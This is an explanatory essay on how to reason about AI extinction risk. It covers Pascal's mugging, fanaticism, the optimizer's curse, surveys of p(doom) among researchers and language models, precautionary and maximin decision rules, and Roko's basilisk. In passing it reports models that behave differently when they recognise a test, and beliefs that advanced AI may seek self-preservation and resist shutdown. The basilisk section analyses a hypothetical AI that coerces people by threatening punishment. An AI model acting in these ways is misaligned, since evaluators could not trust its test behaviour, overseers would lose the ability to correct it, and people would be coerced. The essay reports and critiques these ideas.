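Balfour's mugger then points out that every other decision has the same structure. If Pascal drives to one grocery shop, he might collide with a diplomat who is about to prevent a nuclear war. Pascal replies that the other shop has bright orange packaging, which might make some future leader more impulsive, and he hopes the two dangers cancel out. But they are unlikely to do so exactly, and with ten quadrillion lives at stake, even the slightest difference outweighs the price of the groceries. Pascal would have to spend his life working out which of his actions was least likely to end the world, and he would have to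 commit murder if he calculated that it was the safest option.

If this reasoning is sound, any absurd danger could apparently win funding. A cult could ask for people's savings to keep a sea monster asleep, and nobody can show that the chance of the monster waking is zero. Defenders of expected value reply that money is limited, so it would go only to the few causes with the highest expected value. But it could still go to the wrong ones, because the ranking depends on tiny probabilities that nobody can estimate.

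The journalist Dylan Matthews made a similar complaint in 2015. People at a conference on effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, had told him that reducing AI risk was worthwhile however small the chance of success. He answered that nobody could tell whether the chance was 10⁻¹⁵ or 10⁻⁵⁰. *A response to Matthews on AI Risk* objects that his doubts about AI are no reason to choose numbers this low, and that someone who is simply unsure should be closer to 50 per cent. That is reasonable when the question is whether advanced AI is possible, but someone quite unsure about that can still be nearly certain that a $1,000 donation will not save humanity.

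### Large risks and small ones

Brennan argues that most people who work on AI risk do not rely on tiny probabilities. The people Brennan interviewed put the chance of human extinction in the next decade at figures such as 10, 20 or 50 per cent, and a few said 99. None of them said the chance was one in a sextillion but worth worrying about because the future is so big. Brennan's own guess is about 1 per cent, roughly the proportion of people who have red hair, and people deal with probabilities of that size all the time. Some advocates have used the weaker argument from tiny probabilities, and a reader who attended the 2015 conference confirmed hearing it there. But there may still be better arguments for the same conclusion.

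Even much smaller risks can deserve attention. Jet engines fail about once in 400,000 hours of flight, and engine failure causes a fatal crash in fewer than one in a million flights. Airlines still train pilots to handle engine failure, and nobody considers this a case of Pascal's mugging. Astronomers also search for large asteroids, although the chance that one will devastate the planet this century is around one in a million or less. A risk of one in a million is not too small to act on, though one in a quadrillion might be.

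The probabilities in these examples are based on evidence, since engineers have records of engine failures and astronomers can count asteroids. Pascal made up his one in 10 quadrillion on the spot, and it could easily be wrong by a factor of a billion. On this view, a probability is suspect when it is both tiny and unsupported. A well-supported chance of one in a trillion could still be a good reason to act if acting took few resources and the stakes were high enough.

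Estimates of AI risk, by contrast, are large but poorly supported. Some sceptics who call AI risk "Pascalian" mean that its probability has no solid basis, and citing a figure of 10 per cent does not answer them. They may be right about the evidence, but their objection differs from the one in Bostrom's dialogue. Even if 10 per cent is ten times too high, the true figure is 1 per cent, which is still an ordinary probability.

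### The chance that one person makes the difference

The philosopher Elliott Thornley thinks both sides have been arguing about the probability of disaster, when what matters is the probability that a given action will avert it. In *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high* (2026), he imagines that God will toss a coin at the end of time and send everyone to heaven if it lands heads or to hell if it lands tails. A stranger offers to make it land heads in return for a wallet. The 50 per cent chance of hell is no reason to pay, because the stranger almost certainly can't do what he says. Similarly, a high overall risk from AI does not by itself show that any one person can reduce it.

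For illustration, if the risk of extinction were 5 per cent and a whole field of research could cut it by a thousandth, the risk would fall to 4.995 per cent.

| Action | Chance of averting extinction | Lives counted | Expected lives saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole field's research | 1 in 20,000 | 8 billion | 400,000 |
| One person's thousandth share of it | 1 in 20 million | 8 billion | 400 |
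| A long shot with a 10⁻¹⁵ chance | 1 in a quadrillion | 8 billion | 0.000008 |
| The same long shot, counting future people | 1 in a quadrillion | 10 quadrillion | 10 |

The field's research looks worthwhile for its benefits to people alive today, and so does one person's share of it. The long shot is worthwhile only if we count vast numbers of future people, so it is the only action in the table that depends on the mugger's reasoning. A person deciding whether to work on AI risk should ask which row their case resembles. A talented researcher with a good idea may contribute far more than an average share, while the thousandth person to join may contribute less because earlier researchers have already taken on the most promising projects.

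One person's chance in the example is 1 in 20 million, which is below the 1 in a million that people accept in aviation and closer to the odds that political campaigners face. *A response to Matthews on AI Risk* quotes Rob Wiblin's estimate that a volunteer in an American presidential campaign has between a 1 in 100,000 and a 1 in 10 million chance of changing the result. Few people say these odds make campaigning irrational, because many small contributions add up to a large one. Readers of Thornley's post made the same point about AI, arguing that if a thousand people each make a small difference and together reduce the danger, it must be wrong to advise each of them not to bother.

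This reply works only if the contributions add up. A thousand people who each buy Balfour's stranger a pint have a better chance than one person does, but still almost none. Thornley thinks most people's chances are good enough, since nobody is more than about four acquaintances away from a president or the head of an AI company. That is weak evidence, because almost everyone else is just as close, including people who want those leaders to do the opposite.

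In the thread *Is voting a Pascal's mugging?*, another reader replied that the stranger in Thornley's story can only help or do nothing, whereas AI safety work can also make matters worse. Thornley agreed that people should take this into account. If one person's work in the example had a 60 per cent chance of lowering the risk by the amount shown and a 40 per cent chance of raising it by the same amount, the expected benefit would fall from 400 lives to 80. If the work were more likely to raise the risk than to lower it, the person should not do it, however great the danger.

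The overall risk matters much more directly for a government than for an individual. A state can regulate companies, pay for research and negotiate with other states, so a large danger much more plausibly gives it a large chance of helping. Thornley accepts this and says his objection concerns people deciding what to do with their own lives. A high estimate of AI risk therefore supports public spending on the problem more strongly than it supports any one person's career change.

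### Whether tiny probabilities may be ignored

Philosophers call a theory of choice fanatical if it implies that any certain benefit, however good, is worse than a chance, however tiny, of a large enough benefit. Expected value theory is fanatical if there is no limit to how good an outcome can be. Most people find fanaticism absurd, but it is surprisingly hard to avoid.

Suppose someone can either save one life for certain or take a 99.9 per cent chance of saving a million lives. The gamble seems clearly better. Reducing the chance by a further 0.1 per cent while multiplying the number of lives by a million would be better still. After about 34,500 such exchanges, the chance has fallen to 10⁻¹⁵ and the number of lives is unimaginably large. If every exchange is an improvement, and if A is better than C whenever A is better than B and B is better than C, then the final gamble must be better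 than saving one life for certain.

Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas use sequences of this kind to show that every theory has one of three unwelcome implications. On a reckless theory, one should take the final gamble. On a timid theory, one should at some point turn down an enormous increase in the benefit to avoid a very slight increase in the risk of getting nothing. A theory that is neither reckless nor timid implies that A can be better than B and B better than C without A being better than C. Hayden Wilkinson defends the reckless answer in *In Defense of Fanaticism*, arguing that the alternatives are worse, partly because some of them make the right choice depend on events in distant places or the remote past that the choice cannot affect.

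Critics such as Bradley Monton prefer the timid view that a reasonable person may treat probabilities below some threshold as zero. This blocks the mugger's argument, but the threshold's effect depends on how people divide up their choices. Suppose the threshold is one in a million. Each of the thousand researchers in the example would then ignore a 1 in 20 million chance and not do the work, and the field would lose research that saves 400,000 lives in expectation. A threshold of one in a quadrillion would avoid that result, but the same problem would arise for a larger group whose members each contributed less. The rule works better if people apply it to what a whole group can achieve, though it is then unclear who belongs to the group.

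Others put a limit on how good or bad an outcome can be. If nothing can be worth more than some amount B, a benefit with probability p is worth at most p × B, so the mugger cannot make up for a tiny p by promising more. The drawback is that once an outcome is near the limit, saving another trillion lives adds almost nothing to its value. The limit may also fail to block every argument that rests on a tiny probability, because B could be very large.

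If the relevant chance is at least one in a few million, and the lives of people alive today are enough to justify the cost, we can decide about AI without settling this dispute. Someone who relies on ten quadrillion future lives to justify acting on a one in a quadrillion chance does have to settle it, and would be wrong to present the conclusion as simple arithmetic.

Infinite stakes cause a separate problem. In *AI vs The Bomb*, the philosopher Don Howard accuses people who warn of extinction of committing an "apocalyptic fallacy". If they treat extinction as infinitely bad, it outweighs everything else in a cost-benefit analysis, however unlikely it is, and nobody can weigh the options rationally. The calculation also gives no reason to prefer a policy with a 1 per cent chance of extinction to one with a 2 per cent chance, because both have an expected value of minus infinity. But people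 who worry about extinction do not have to treat it as infinitely bad. The deaths of eight billion people and the loss of ten quadrillion future lives would both be finite losses.

### Why speculative estimates tend to be too favourable

Someone who picks the project with the highest estimated benefit from many will usually be disappointed, a problem known as the optimizer's curse. Every estimate contains errors, and the top project is more likely than the others to have errors in its favour. Suppose ten projects would each save 100 lives, and the estimates are typically wrong by 50 lives in either direction. The highest estimate will be about 177 lives on average. If the typical error is 200 lives, it will be about 408. Because larger errors produce higher top estimates, the most speculative projects tend to look the most impressive even when they are no better than the rest.

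The remedy is to move each estimate towards what similar projects usually achieve, and to move it further when the estimate is less reliable. If benefits and errors both follow bell curves, the adjusted estimate is:

m + (e − m) × s² ÷ (s² + u²)

Here m is the average benefit of similar projects, s is how much they typically vary, e is the new project's estimate and u is its typical error. Suppose similar projects save 10 lives on average and typically vary by 10, and someone estimates that a new one will save 1,000. If the estimate's typical error is 10 lives, the adjusted figure is 505. If its typical error is 1,000, the adjusted figure is 10.1, barely above the average for similar projects.

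Brennan says that, on fairly reasonable assumptions, people would do better by always choosing the less speculative project, no matter how much better the speculative one looked. This conclusion depends heavily on the assumptions. In some fields a few projects achieve thousands of times more than the average, and someone who assumed a bell curve would wrongly dismiss them as errors. A simple comparison of estimates also leaves out the evidence a research programme can gather to reduce u.

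The curse applies to dangers as well as projects. People who look through a long list of possible catastrophes and choose AI because its estimated risk is highest have probably chosen one whose estimate is too high. That is a reason to lower the estimate, but not from 5 per cent to one in a quadrillion. Estimates of what a person can do about the danger are more prone to this error, because people make them by multiplying several uncertain figures and have an obvious interest in believing that their own work matters.

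### Where the estimates come from

The largest source of figures is a series of surveys by AI Impacts, a research project, of people who have published at leading AI conferences. The 2023 survey asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the 1,321 researchers who answered that version of the question gave a median of 5 per cent and a mean of 16.2 per cent. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports on the next round, which AI Impacts carried out in December 2024 and published in September 2026. The median doubled to 10 per cent, while the mean rose only to 18.3 per cent. When AI Impacts combined three versions of the question, about half of the researchers gave at least 10 per cent and about a quarter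 at least 25 per cent.

A median of 10 per cent is far from tiny, but the survey's respondents may not represent everyone who knows about AI. AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses, and only about one in ten people replied. People who worry about AI may have been more or less willing than others to answer. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, since the companies now publish less at the conferences from which AI Impacts drew its list. The answers also depend heavily on wording. The researchers gave a median date of 2042 for when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, but 2098 for when machines could take over every occupation, which sounds like nearly the same thing.

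Other groups give very different figures. At a public event at Harvard, the audience's median estimate before the discussion was between 40 and 60 per cent, presumably because people who fear AI are more likely to attend. Prominent individuals disagree even more. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists figures from 99.9 per cent for Roman Yampolskiy to under 0.01 per cent for Yann LeCun, and warns that people mean different things by "doom".

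That warning applies to several recent estimates that appear to agree. Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at the AI company Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that he thought there was a greater than 10 per cent chance of AI killing all humans within a decade. Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* adds that this was his personal view and that he considered the risk from current models low. According to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton called 10 per cent "not an unreasonable estimate" in the same month, also for the next decade, but said that nobody knows how to estimate it. The median answer from researchers in the AI Impacts survey was also 10 per cent, but their question had no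 deadline and included disempowerment. Hubinger and Hinton are therefore considerably more pessimistic than the median researcher, even though all three figures are about 10 per cent.

*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (November 2026) reports how 241 models from 33 developers answered the survey's question. The median was 10.0 per cent, in line with the apparent consensus, and nine in ten models gave between 3.5 and 15.8 per cent. The models agreed much more closely than human experts do, but their estimates are not independent. Developers train their models on much of the same text, which includes people's estimates of AI risk, so the models may largely be repeating an already familiar human figure.

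### Why the experts disagree

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people with experience in AI, mostly academic researchers, to find out why estimates of P(doom), the informal name for the chance of an AI catastrophe, differ so much. Respondents rated how far they agreed with nine statements, and their answers showed two clusters of beliefs. Some people see AI as a controllable tool. They tend to think that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always switch them off, and that others exaggerate the risk of catastrophe. Other people see advanced AI as an agent that may be impossible to control, and expect it to develop a drive to preserve itself.

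Seventy-seven per cent of the respondents agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43 per cent agreed that people generally overstate those risks. So at least a fifth must have agreed with both statements. The two are compatible, because a person can think that a 10 per cent estimate of the risk is much too high and that a 1 per cent risk is still a reason for concern.

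Field also found that many experts did not know the arguments they were rejecting. Sixty-three per cent had at most heard the name of instrumental convergence, the argument that power and survival help with almost any goal. Among those familiar with scalable oversight, the study of how to supervise AI systems more capable than their supervisors, 15 per cent thought that people can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41 per cent of the rest. Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with safety research rather than disagreement with it.

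The survey gives only limited support for this explanation. People who already worry about AI are more likely to read about its dangers, so the worry may come before the knowledge. Most of the safety researchers in the sample, who were well informed and worried, came from a fellowship programme in which Field had taken part. There was also only a weak correlation, 0.23, between knowing about instrumental convergence and rejecting the claim that people overstate the risk. It accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation in answers. Field's experiment also counts against the explanation. He gave participants one of four short texts, including a summary of the alignment problem by the computer scientist Stuart Russell and a news article that did not mention extinction. None of the texts clearly changed people's views. A few minutes of reading may be too little to change anyone's mind, but the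 result gives no reason to expect that sceptics would become more worried if they knew more.

### Whether the estimates can guide policy

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good forecasting record would not make someone's estimate of extinction risk reliable, because such records consist mainly of fairly common events, and skill at predicting those may not carry over to rare disasters. Testing forecasters directly on rare disasters would be very slow. Suppose a forecaster gives a 3 per cent chance to each of many unrelated disasters whose true chance is 0.1 per cent. After 30 questions, probably no disaster will have happened, but there would be a 40 per cent chance of that result even if the forecaster were right. It would take about 100 questions without a disaster to bring this chance down to 5 per cent.

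Critics also say the surveys create some of the concern they measure. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objects to how AI Impacts framed its question. Asking about extinction may well lead people to take the idea more seriously than they otherwise would, but that could hardly explain all of a 10 per cent median, since respondents were free to write zero.

Policymakers can also use expert opinion without a probability. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the AI researchers in a recent survey favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced systems. They could hold that view for many reasons, and a legislator can ask them why. Their answers would be more useful than a percentage in defending a restriction publicly.

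The unreliability of these estimates matters more when a different number would change the decision. In the illustrative example, one person's share of the research saves 400 lives in expectation if the risk is 5 per cent and 40 if it is 0.5 per cent. Either result could justify paying for the research. A law that placed a heavy burden on everyone might be worthwhile at 5 per cent but not at 0.5 per cent, and nobody can say with confidence which estimate is closer to the truth. The objection applies equally to low estimates, so a government that refuses to act on a 5 per cent estimate because it is unreliable cannot then rely on an estimate of one in a million to dismiss the risk.

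## Decide what to do when no probability can be given

Governments have to decide how to treat AI even if nobody can say how likely a catastrophe is, and leaving the technology alone is also a decision. Philosophers and lawyers have proposed several rules for choosing without a probability. These rules sometimes lead to opposite decisions, so it matters which one a person uses and why.

### Risk, uncertainty and ignorance

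Decision theorists speak of risk when people know the possible outcomes of a choice and their probabilities, as in roulette. Under Knightian uncertainty, people know only the possible outcomes, and under ignorance they cannot even list those. The economist John Maynard Keynes gave the price of copper twenty years ahead as an example of uncertainty and wrote, "We simply do not know." If Carpenter and colleagues are right, advanced AI involves some ignorance as well as uncertainty.

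Without a probability, an expected-value calculation often has no answer. Suppose a restriction on AI would reduce society's well-being by 10 units and prevent a catastrophe that would reduce it by 1,000. The restriction is worthwhile if the chance of the catastrophe is above 1 per cent. Someone who knows only that the chance is between 0.1 and 20 per cent cannot tell whether to adopt it, but someone who knows that it is between 2 and 20 per cent can. In *Knightian Uncertainty in the Regulatory Context*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls cases where only a range is known bounded uncertainty, and advises regulators to check whether every value in the range leads to the same decision. For example, a rule that costs $100 million and brings benefits of between $150 million and $5 billion is worthwhile even at the low end of the range.

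The range for AI is probably too wide, given how much prominent people's estimates of doom differ. One option is to treat all outcomes as equally likely, but the probability of catastrophe then depends on how a person lists them. Listing "catastrophe" and "no catastrophe" gives 50 per cent, while splitting the second into "large benefits" and "small benefits" gives 33 per cent. Another option is to adopt the average opinion, as people do when they quote the median from a survey. Keynes described this habit too, and thought it liable to collapse when people know very little about the future.

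The economist Milton Friedman denied that uncertainty differs from risk, because people's choices reveal the probabilities they assign. Sunstein replies that an observer could also infer probabilities from how his two Labradors behave around cars and strangers, though the dogs may have no idea what the real odds are. A number inferred from someone's behaviour may therefore have no evidence behind it. Rough judgements may still be useful, however, and Sunstein himself thinks complete uncertainty is rare.

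### Jonas's heuristics of fear

The philosopher Hans Jonas argued in *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979; English edition 1984) that technology had outgrown traditional ethics because its effects could now reach people in the distant future. Immanuel Kant's best-known moral test is whether a person could want everyone to act on the same principle. Jonas objected that people could consistently want to live well at the expense of later generations. He proposed instead that people act only in ways compatible with the continued existence of genuine human life.

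To apply this principle, Jonas asks people to imagine the long-term effects of a technology, including the worst ones, and to respond with fear. *Entre a destruição e a redenção* (Henriques, 2025) distinguishes this fear, which is supposed to make people take responsibility for what they do, from the kind that paralyses. Jonas calls his method a "heuristics of fear" because fear helps people discover what they value. They often notice how much something matters only when they might lose it.

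When forecasts conflict, Hans Jonas gives priority to the bad one. Bertrand Guillaume, in *The Roots of Hans Jonas' Ethics of the Future, and Precaution* (2019), connects this with the fact that modern technology's effects exceed people's ability to predict them and many are irreversible. A society that wrongly rejects a technology can usually adopt it later, but if it accepts one that causes extinction, nobody will be left to correct the mistake. Claremont Review of Books' *Technology Philosophy and Faith* quotes Jonas's rule that humanity's existence must never be "made a stake in the hazards of action". Jonas tried to derive this rule from a theory that life is good in itself. Guillaume thinks the derivation fails, but people can agree that extinction must be avoided without accepting the theory.

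Some philosophers treat giving priority to the bad forecast as a rule about how to weigh evidence. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* reports the objection that anyone who regularly gives evidence of danger more weight than evidence of safety will end up with distorted beliefs. A regulator can avoid this by acting on the bad forecast without believing it, just as people insure their houses without expecting a fire.

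Henriques uses Jonas to defend Yudkowsky's call, published in *Time* in March 2023, for an indefinite, worldwide halt to developing the most powerful AI. Yudkowsky had declined to sign the open letter asking for a six-month pause because he thought it could take thirty years or more to make superhuman AI safe. He wanted governments to shut down the largest computer clusters, track the specialised chips used in them, and destroy data centres that broke the ban, by air strike if necessary. Henriques says he cannot judge the technical case, but that on Jonas's principle the mere possibility of extinction is enough to justify a halt. He argues that if AI's critics are right and development continues, everyone dies and later generations are never born, whereas if its enthusiasts are right and development stops, the world loses only some technological progress and commercial competition.

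Henriques understates the harm the second mistake could do. An indefinite halt could lead to many deaths if AI would have produced new medicines, and an air strike on another country's data centre could start a war. A follower of Jonas would have to heed the bad forecasts about the halt too. The argument would also apply to almost any new technology, since it requires only a mere possibility of extinction. Yudkowsky does not rely on this argument. He argues from probability, because he thinks that superhuman AI built under present conditions would most likely kill everyone.

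### Weak and strong precaution

The precautionary principle has a similar aim, but its versions differ greatly in what they require. The best-known weak version is in the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992. Under this version, governments facing a threat of serious or irreversible damage may not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures, but they don't have to take any particular measure.

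About 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists wrote a strong version of the precautionary principle at the Wingspread conference in 1998. Under it, people should take precautions whenever an activity threatens health or the environment, and those who want to carry on the activity have the burden of proof. An AI company would therefore have to show that its next system was safe, which may be impossible before the system is built.

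Sunstein has proposed a narrower rule for catastrophes. Under the version in *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), special precautions against the worst case make sense when an outcome could be catastrophic, partly because people tend to underestimate the expected value of catastrophic losses. This version does not cover minor hazards but can justify much more expensive measures than the Rio Declaration does.

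*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a paper on international law, reports that opponents of AI regulation use scientific uncertainty as a reason to ignore calls for action on extinction risk. This suggests that Sunstein is wrong to dismiss the weak version as trivial on the grounds that everyone already accepts that regulators can act without proof. The weak version is enough to answer these opponents, but they could still object that a particular measure costs too much.

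### Maximin and regret

Maximin is a more exact rule for choosing without probabilities. A person who follows it chooses the option whose worst outcome is least bad. An alternative is to minimise regret, which is the difference between an option's result and the best result possible in the same circumstances. A person who follows this rule chooses the option whose largest possible regret is smallest.

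The two rules can give different answers about whether to halt AI development. In the table below, an AI catastrophe is a loss of 100 units, and a halt loses benefits worth 20. The numbers are invented, but the structure follows an example by the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson about whether to treat a dying lake with a chemical that might save it, might be unnecessary or might be useless.

| Option | Danger is real, halt would prevent it | No danger | Danger is real, halt would fail | Worst outcome | Largest regret |
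|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | −100 | 0 | −100 | −100 | 80 |
| Halt | −20 | −20 | −120 | −120 | 20 |

Under maximin, the world should continue, because the worst outcome is to give up the benefits of AI and suffer the catastrophe anyway. Under the regret rule, it should halt, because continuing when a halt would have worked leaves the world 80 units worse off than it could have been, while an unnecessary or useless halt leaves it only 20 units worse off.

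Now suppose that a halt is certain to work, which removes the third column of outcomes, and that the lost benefits are worth 60. This reverses both results. The worst outcome is −60 from halting and −100 from continuing, so maximin favours a halt. But an unnecessary halt would cause a regret of 60, while continuing into a catastrophe would cause a regret of only 40, so the regret rule favours continuing. In general, if a halt is certain to work, maximin favours it whenever the lost benefits are smaller than the loss from a catastrophe, and the regret rule favours it only when they are less than half that loss.

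Neither rule is always more cautious than the other. Both depend on which circumstances a person includes, which is a serious weakness when the list is incomplete. Hansson prefers maximin because he thinks precaution means avoiding the worst case. Others prefer the regret rule because it takes lost benefits into account.

Maximin would be an absurd rule for every decision, since it forbids risking a trivial loss for an enormous gain. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner, adapting John Rawls, limits it to cases where nobody has reliable probabilities, the worst outcomes of the rejected options are unacceptable, the threats are realistic, and the people choosing care little about gains beyond the minimum that maximin guarantees. He imagines a choice between two gambles. One pays $100 or gets you shot, and the other pays $50 or gets you a slap on the wrist. If you know nothing about the odds, the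 extra $50 is not worth the danger.

An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, describes AI as a prime example of a technology that calls for maximin. The condition about gains is the hardest to meet. Sunstein points out that removing AI's worst cases would also remove extraordinary gains in money, health and safety. He adds that a society facing many uncertain catastrophes might spend everything on a few of them and have nothing left for a very bad harm with a 90 per cent chance of happening. He also notes that defenders of maximin used to apply it to nuclear power and genetically modified crops, examples that now look badly out of date. These examples show how easily people can underrate what they give up.

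### Whether precaution forbids everything

The best-known objection to the strong principle is that a rule against creating risks forbids every option. Sunstein (2003) argues in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* that regulation, inaction and everything in between all create risks. Continuing to develop AI might end in extinction, but halting might deprive patients of treatments or give the lead to a country that ignores the ban. Sunstein's *Paralyzing Principle*, published by the Cato Institute, argues that such a principle offers no guidance.

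Defenders reply that Sunstein has chosen an unusually crude version of the principle. Most versions apply only to severe dangers, and the dangers of acting and not acting are rarely equal. Early precautions against asbestos, for instance, would have prevented a great deal of lung disease. This is a good reply when only one option threatens a catastrophe. It is less convincing for a halt to AI, because a war over enforcement or a pandemic that AI might have helped to stop could also be catastrophic. A supporter of the halt has to compare these dangers without guidance from the principle.

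A plausibility threshold removes some of the competing dangers. The philosopher David Resnik recommends reasonable measures against threats that are serious and plausible, judging plausibility by criteria such as precedent, analogy and fit with established science. A threat can be plausible in this sense even if it is very unlikely. A threshold set as a probability would bring back the original problem, as *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness* (2026) shows for rules that would protect any AI with a significant probability of being sentient. If nobody can say whether an AI meets the threshold, nobody can confidently apply the rule. Resnik's test is vaguer but easier to use. It would exclude a sea monster that wakes unless people pay a cult, but loss of control would probably pass, given the experiments that Uuk and colleagues graded.

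The second reply is that the cost of a precaution should be proportionate to the threat. Nobody can calculate the right amount without a probability, but people can still compare the cost with the size of the harm and with cheaper ways to prevent it. Sunstein objects that this kind of rule gives clear answers only in easy cases, such as paying a dollar to remove a possible catastrophe. He is right, but even the easy cases are worth pointing out because governments often neglect cheap precautions.

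The third reply is to prefer measures that people can reverse. Such measures have option value, meaning the value of being able to choose later with better information. Suppose a new AI system would bring a benefit of 10 if it is safe and a loss of 100 if it is not. Waiting a year costs 2 and would reveal which it is. If p is the chance that the system is dangerous, the expected values are:

Build now: 10(1 − p) − 100p = 10 − 110p

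Wait a year: 8(1 − p) − 2p = 8 − 10p

Never build: 0

Waiting is better than building now if p is above 2 per cent, but a permanent ban is better than building now only if p is above about 9 per cent. Someone who cannot estimate p precisely can therefore justify a delay much more easily than a ban. This holds only if people learn something during the delay. Otherwise, they have lost 2 and face the same choice.

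Delays can also do irreversible harm, since people who die waiting for a treatment will not benefit when it arrives. In *Irreversibility* (2010), Sunstein observes that every loss is irreversible in some sense, because time does not run backwards. He distinguishes the value of keeping options open from the particular harm of losing something unique. Extinction is irreversible in both ways, since it removes every later option and nothing could replace what it destroys.

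### One decision or many

Cappelen and colleagues thought governments were more likely to ban dangerous AI research because of an accident than because of careful reflection. In *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle*, Vredenburgh (2025) gives another reason to expect little from reflection. Even politicians who accepted the precautionary principle could reach opposite conclusions, because it does not specify whether to judge each decision about AI separately or all of them together.

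Suppose the principle forbids any activity with more than a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, and each new AI model adds a 0.1 per cent chance. Every model passes the test, but the chance that at least one of a hundred models causes a catastrophe is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5 per cent, which is far above the limit. A politician who looks at one model at a time may even feel obliged to approve it, since it would improve medicine or public services and add very little danger. The threshold is also vague in practice, so no single model clearly takes the total over it.

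Vredenburgh compares this with the financial system before the crisis. Over decades banks held less and less cash in reserve, but they could borrow from one another when they ran short, so no failure prompted stricter rules. Central banks now use stress tests to look for such weaknesses before a shock exposes them, and she would like similar tests of how vulnerable other institutions are to AI.

She also warns against relying on an accident. If a regulator kept safety rules loose in the hope that a disaster would win support for a ban, they would be using the disaster's victims as a mere means. Cappelen and colleagues reply that they never proposed causing or allowing accidents, only making good use of any that happen.

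On the principle itself, they answer that this year's development makes next year's more likely, because society comes to depend on AI and finds it harder to give up. Anyone judging a single decision should include this effect. The total danger will also cross the threshold at some point, so an ideal regulator would impose a ban then, even if real regulators could not tell when. The principle therefore sets a limit, but a government that cannot locate it may still go past it. Judging a company's plans for several years at once would help, just as it helps to cap a region's total pollution and not only the smoke from each chimney.

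### Research, outside evaluation and a halt

The rules agree about cheap measures and disagree about expensive ones.

| Rule | Research | Outside evaluation | Halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak precaution | For | For, if the tests are worth their cost | No clear answer |
| Strong precaution | For | For, as a minimum | For, but it also condemns the dangers of a halt |
| Maximin with Gardiner's conditions | For | For, if the delay costs little | For, only if people care little about the lost benefits |
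| Minimising regret | For | For, if the delay costs little | Depends on the lost benefits and whether a halt would work |
| Reversibility | For, because it provides information | For, because it allows a later refusal | For a temporary halt that people use to learn |

Research on loss of control passes every test because little is lost if the danger is not real, and a funder can stop paying at any time. The main exception is research that also makes AI more powerful. It could increase the danger, and nobody can withdraw a discovery once it has spread.

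Outside evaluation means that people independent of a developer test a system before its release. It takes time and money and may expose commercial secrets, but a government that requires it can repeal the requirement if it proves pointless. Its option value depends on the tests being informative and on somebody having the power to stop a release when they go badly. Some models have behaved differently when they identified a situation as a test, which can make the results less informative. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in a World of Uncertainty*, from the American think tank AEI, argues for rules about particular uses of AI and ways of redressing harm after it occurs. That is sensible for a faulty product, but no one can redress extinction, so the worst cases need some check beforehand.

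*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) argues that checking finished systems would be too late. Since nobody can reliably predict when AI will develop dangerous capabilities, it proposes conservative limits that would stop development before anyone trains a dangerous system. Once such a system existed, governments would have to control its use as well as further training. The limits would also have to cover some research, because better methods could make up for less computing power. The paper acknowledges that a shorter pause, such as five years, might reduce the danger substantially but might not be enough.

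This is a good argument for acting early, but uncertainty about where the danger begins does not mean that it is close. A halt would also require the greatest sacrifice of the three measures and be the hardest to make work. Cappelen and colleagues observe that if Europe stopped alone, development would continue in the United States and China, and Europe would lose the benefits without removing the danger. A temporary halt that all the leading countries joined and used for a research programme would be much easier to defend than an indefinite one. Sunstein thinks strong protective measures are reasonable when a catastrophe is a genuine possibility and waiting to learn more would be imprudent. Whether AI has reached that stage is a matter of judgement, and he does not think decision theory can settle it.

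## Test a threat said to come from a future AI

Anyone who makes a threat wants to change what the victim does, so they have little reason to threaten a person who will never give in. An asteroid, by contrast, follows the same path whatever people would pay to avoid it. Roko's basilisk is supposed to be a threat, so whether it gives anyone a reason to act depends on what the AI would gain by punishing people, as well as on how likely such an AI is to exist.

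### Roko's argument

Roko had in mind a kind of AI that Yudkowsky had proposed, which would pursue humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", or roughly what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer. LessWrong, in its own account of the affair, quotes Roko's suggestion that this AI might have committed itself to punishing certain potential donors. They were the ones who knew about existential risks but did not give all their disposable income to reducing them. His argument has six premises:

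1. People will one day build a superintelligence that wants what is best for humanity.
2. It would rather have existed sooner, since about 150,000 people die every day and it could have saved many of them.
3. Some people alive today can predict how it will treat them, and the prospect of punishment would lead them to give more.
4. The AI will reason in a way that makes it worthwhile to punish people for what they did before it existed.
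5. It will be able to punish those people, or copies of them whose suffering they have reason to care about as their own.
6. The extra help will be worth more to the AI than the punishments cost it.

If all six are true, the AI will punish people who foresaw it and gave too little. It will focus on those who have thought about this argument, because they are best able to predict what it will do. The threat cannot influence someone who has never imagined the AI.

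Roko concluded that nobody should build an AI of this kind, not that people should obey it. Another user objected that threats of torture would bring an angry mob to the gates of Yudkowsky's institute instead of more donations, and Roko answered that he was "on the side of the mob with pitchforks". *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk* attributes the common misreading to a mistake about conditionals, since someone who says that building the AI would lead to torture may be arguing against building it. The post adds that websites describing the basilisk as a way to raise money never give an example of anyone using it that way.

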